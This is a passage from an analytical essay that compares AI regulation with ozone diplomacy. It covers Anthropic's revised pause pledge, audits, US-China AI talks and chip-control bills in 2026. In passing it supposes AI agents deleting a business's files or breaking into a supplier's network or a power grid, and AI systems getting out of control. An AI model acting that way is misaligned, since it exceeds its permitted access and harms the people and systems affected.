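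As *ModelTalk* discussed in September, Sacks's later reply to the pacing proposal was about a different question, whether product liability (the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause) was already enough. Amodei answered in November that companies should face both liability and regulation. Liability makes a company pay after the damage is done. For a harm on the scale he describes, the company might not have the money, and the victims might not be able to sue.

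### Could audited models be the substitute?

DuPont supported limits partly because it had a substitute to sell. AI companies have no equivalent to HFC-134a, the chemical that replaced CFCs in refrigerators, but two things might partly serve the same purpose.

Some of the benefit of a safer AI model goes to the buyer, because a business does not want an AI agent that deletes its files or breaks into a supplier's network. Developers can therefore charge for safety without any law. Amodei relies on this when he describes a "Race to the Top," in which good practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors then copy them. He says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

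But preventing a catastrophe protects everyone, including a careless competitor's customers. CFC substitutes had the same problem until governments limited CFCs. The market will probably reward AI companies for preventing the small failures that customers notice, but not for preventing the large ones that Amodei worries about.

The other candidate is audited status. If the law barred unaudited models from important uses, such as banking or government work, audited developers could charge more and would have a reason to defend the rule. This is close to what the ozone treaty did for DuPont. But the rule would be hard to enforce against outsiders. The treaty's members could turn away a shipment of CFCs at the border, but a customer can download an open-weight model from anywhere, and a government cannot recall copies that people already have. Audits could still create a market among large organisations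 that answer to regulators, and these may be Anthropic's most important customers.

Neither candidate helps with the speed limit or with pacing. These measures apply to models before anyone can buy them, and no customer will pay for slower progress. The burden falls on a handful of companies while the public benefits, and companies usually resist rules of that kind. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. DuPont was giving up products that brought in about 2% of its sales, whereas AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business. Self-interest therefore explains the companies' support for audits better than it explains Amodei's support for a speed limit, which is likely to weaken first if competition gets harder.

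### Promises that depend on rivals

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard. Anthropic made a comparable promise in a policy it published in 2023, committing to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning, that a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful one takes its place, resembles the argument about foreign producers. OpenAI had already made a similar change. Its 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down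 AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

The new condition makes Anthropic's pledge much weaker than DuPont's. DuPont's promise depended on evidence about ozone, which its competitors could not change. Once the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, senators could ask DuPont to keep its word, and the company had no good reason to refuse. If a senator asked Anthropic to keep its word, the company would now answer that a competitor was too close. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause would seldom be met.

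The change has some merit. A company damages trust more by breaking a strict promise under pressure than by admitting in advance when it won't act. Anthropic also made its revision public, whereas Richard Heckert of DuPont raised his company's standard of proof without admitting it.

Anthropic has also done more than the revised pledge requires. It held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The November delay did not depend on what rivals did either. DuPont likewise acted in March 1988 sooner than Heckert's raised standard would have required. But outsiders can't count on voluntary restraint, which is the best reason for Amodei's request that Congress put the rules into law.

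### China's answer

Chinese state media read the September essay as an attack. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that the proposal was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from AI governance (quoted by Alberto). The Global Times had better grounds for suspicion than DuPont's European competitors did in 1986, since Amodei wrote openly that he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible.

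Chinese officials were milder. On 16 November a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that she was responding to a declaration on AI supply chains by the United States and nine partners. Three days later, according to China's state news agency as cited by Rediff, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

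Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The ozone treaty used a similar threat, and countries could avoid its restrictions by joining or by meeting the limits. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." If the controls would stay whatever Beijing agreed to, they give it no reason to agree. They may still be worth having for the time they gain, but they would then be more an alternative to a treaty than a means of getting one.

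The two governments began talks on AI in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed days later to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. The channel could matter if, for example, an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack.

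By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. Investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings said an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

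Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In a speech at the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN.

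Ozone diplomacy was further along at a similar point. The Vienna Convention of 1985 also set no limits, but it was a signed treaty with a procedure for adding them, and governments agreed on the limits two years later. The American and Chinese governments have a telephone line that is not yet connected and a spoken understanding about weapons. Neither government gains if an AI system gets out of control, and a treaty could start from that shared interest.

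### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, Lau and colleagues report. Hakeem Jeffries is due to replace Johnson as Speaker. Some Democrats want to go well beyond Amodei. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

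The bill closest to his proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting in November. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Trump can veto any such bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The ozone treaty, by contrast, had the support of a Republican president and a unanimous Senate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative National Review, reported that Amodei's essay met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

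Chip controls have the Republican votes that safety rules lack. Amodei's second essay supported three bills, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, and in November members of both parties were trying to add parts of all three to the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. Support grew after Jensen Huang of Nvidia resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and then, at Trump's urging, got his job back. Both Johnson and Jeffries wanted chip restrictions in the final bill.
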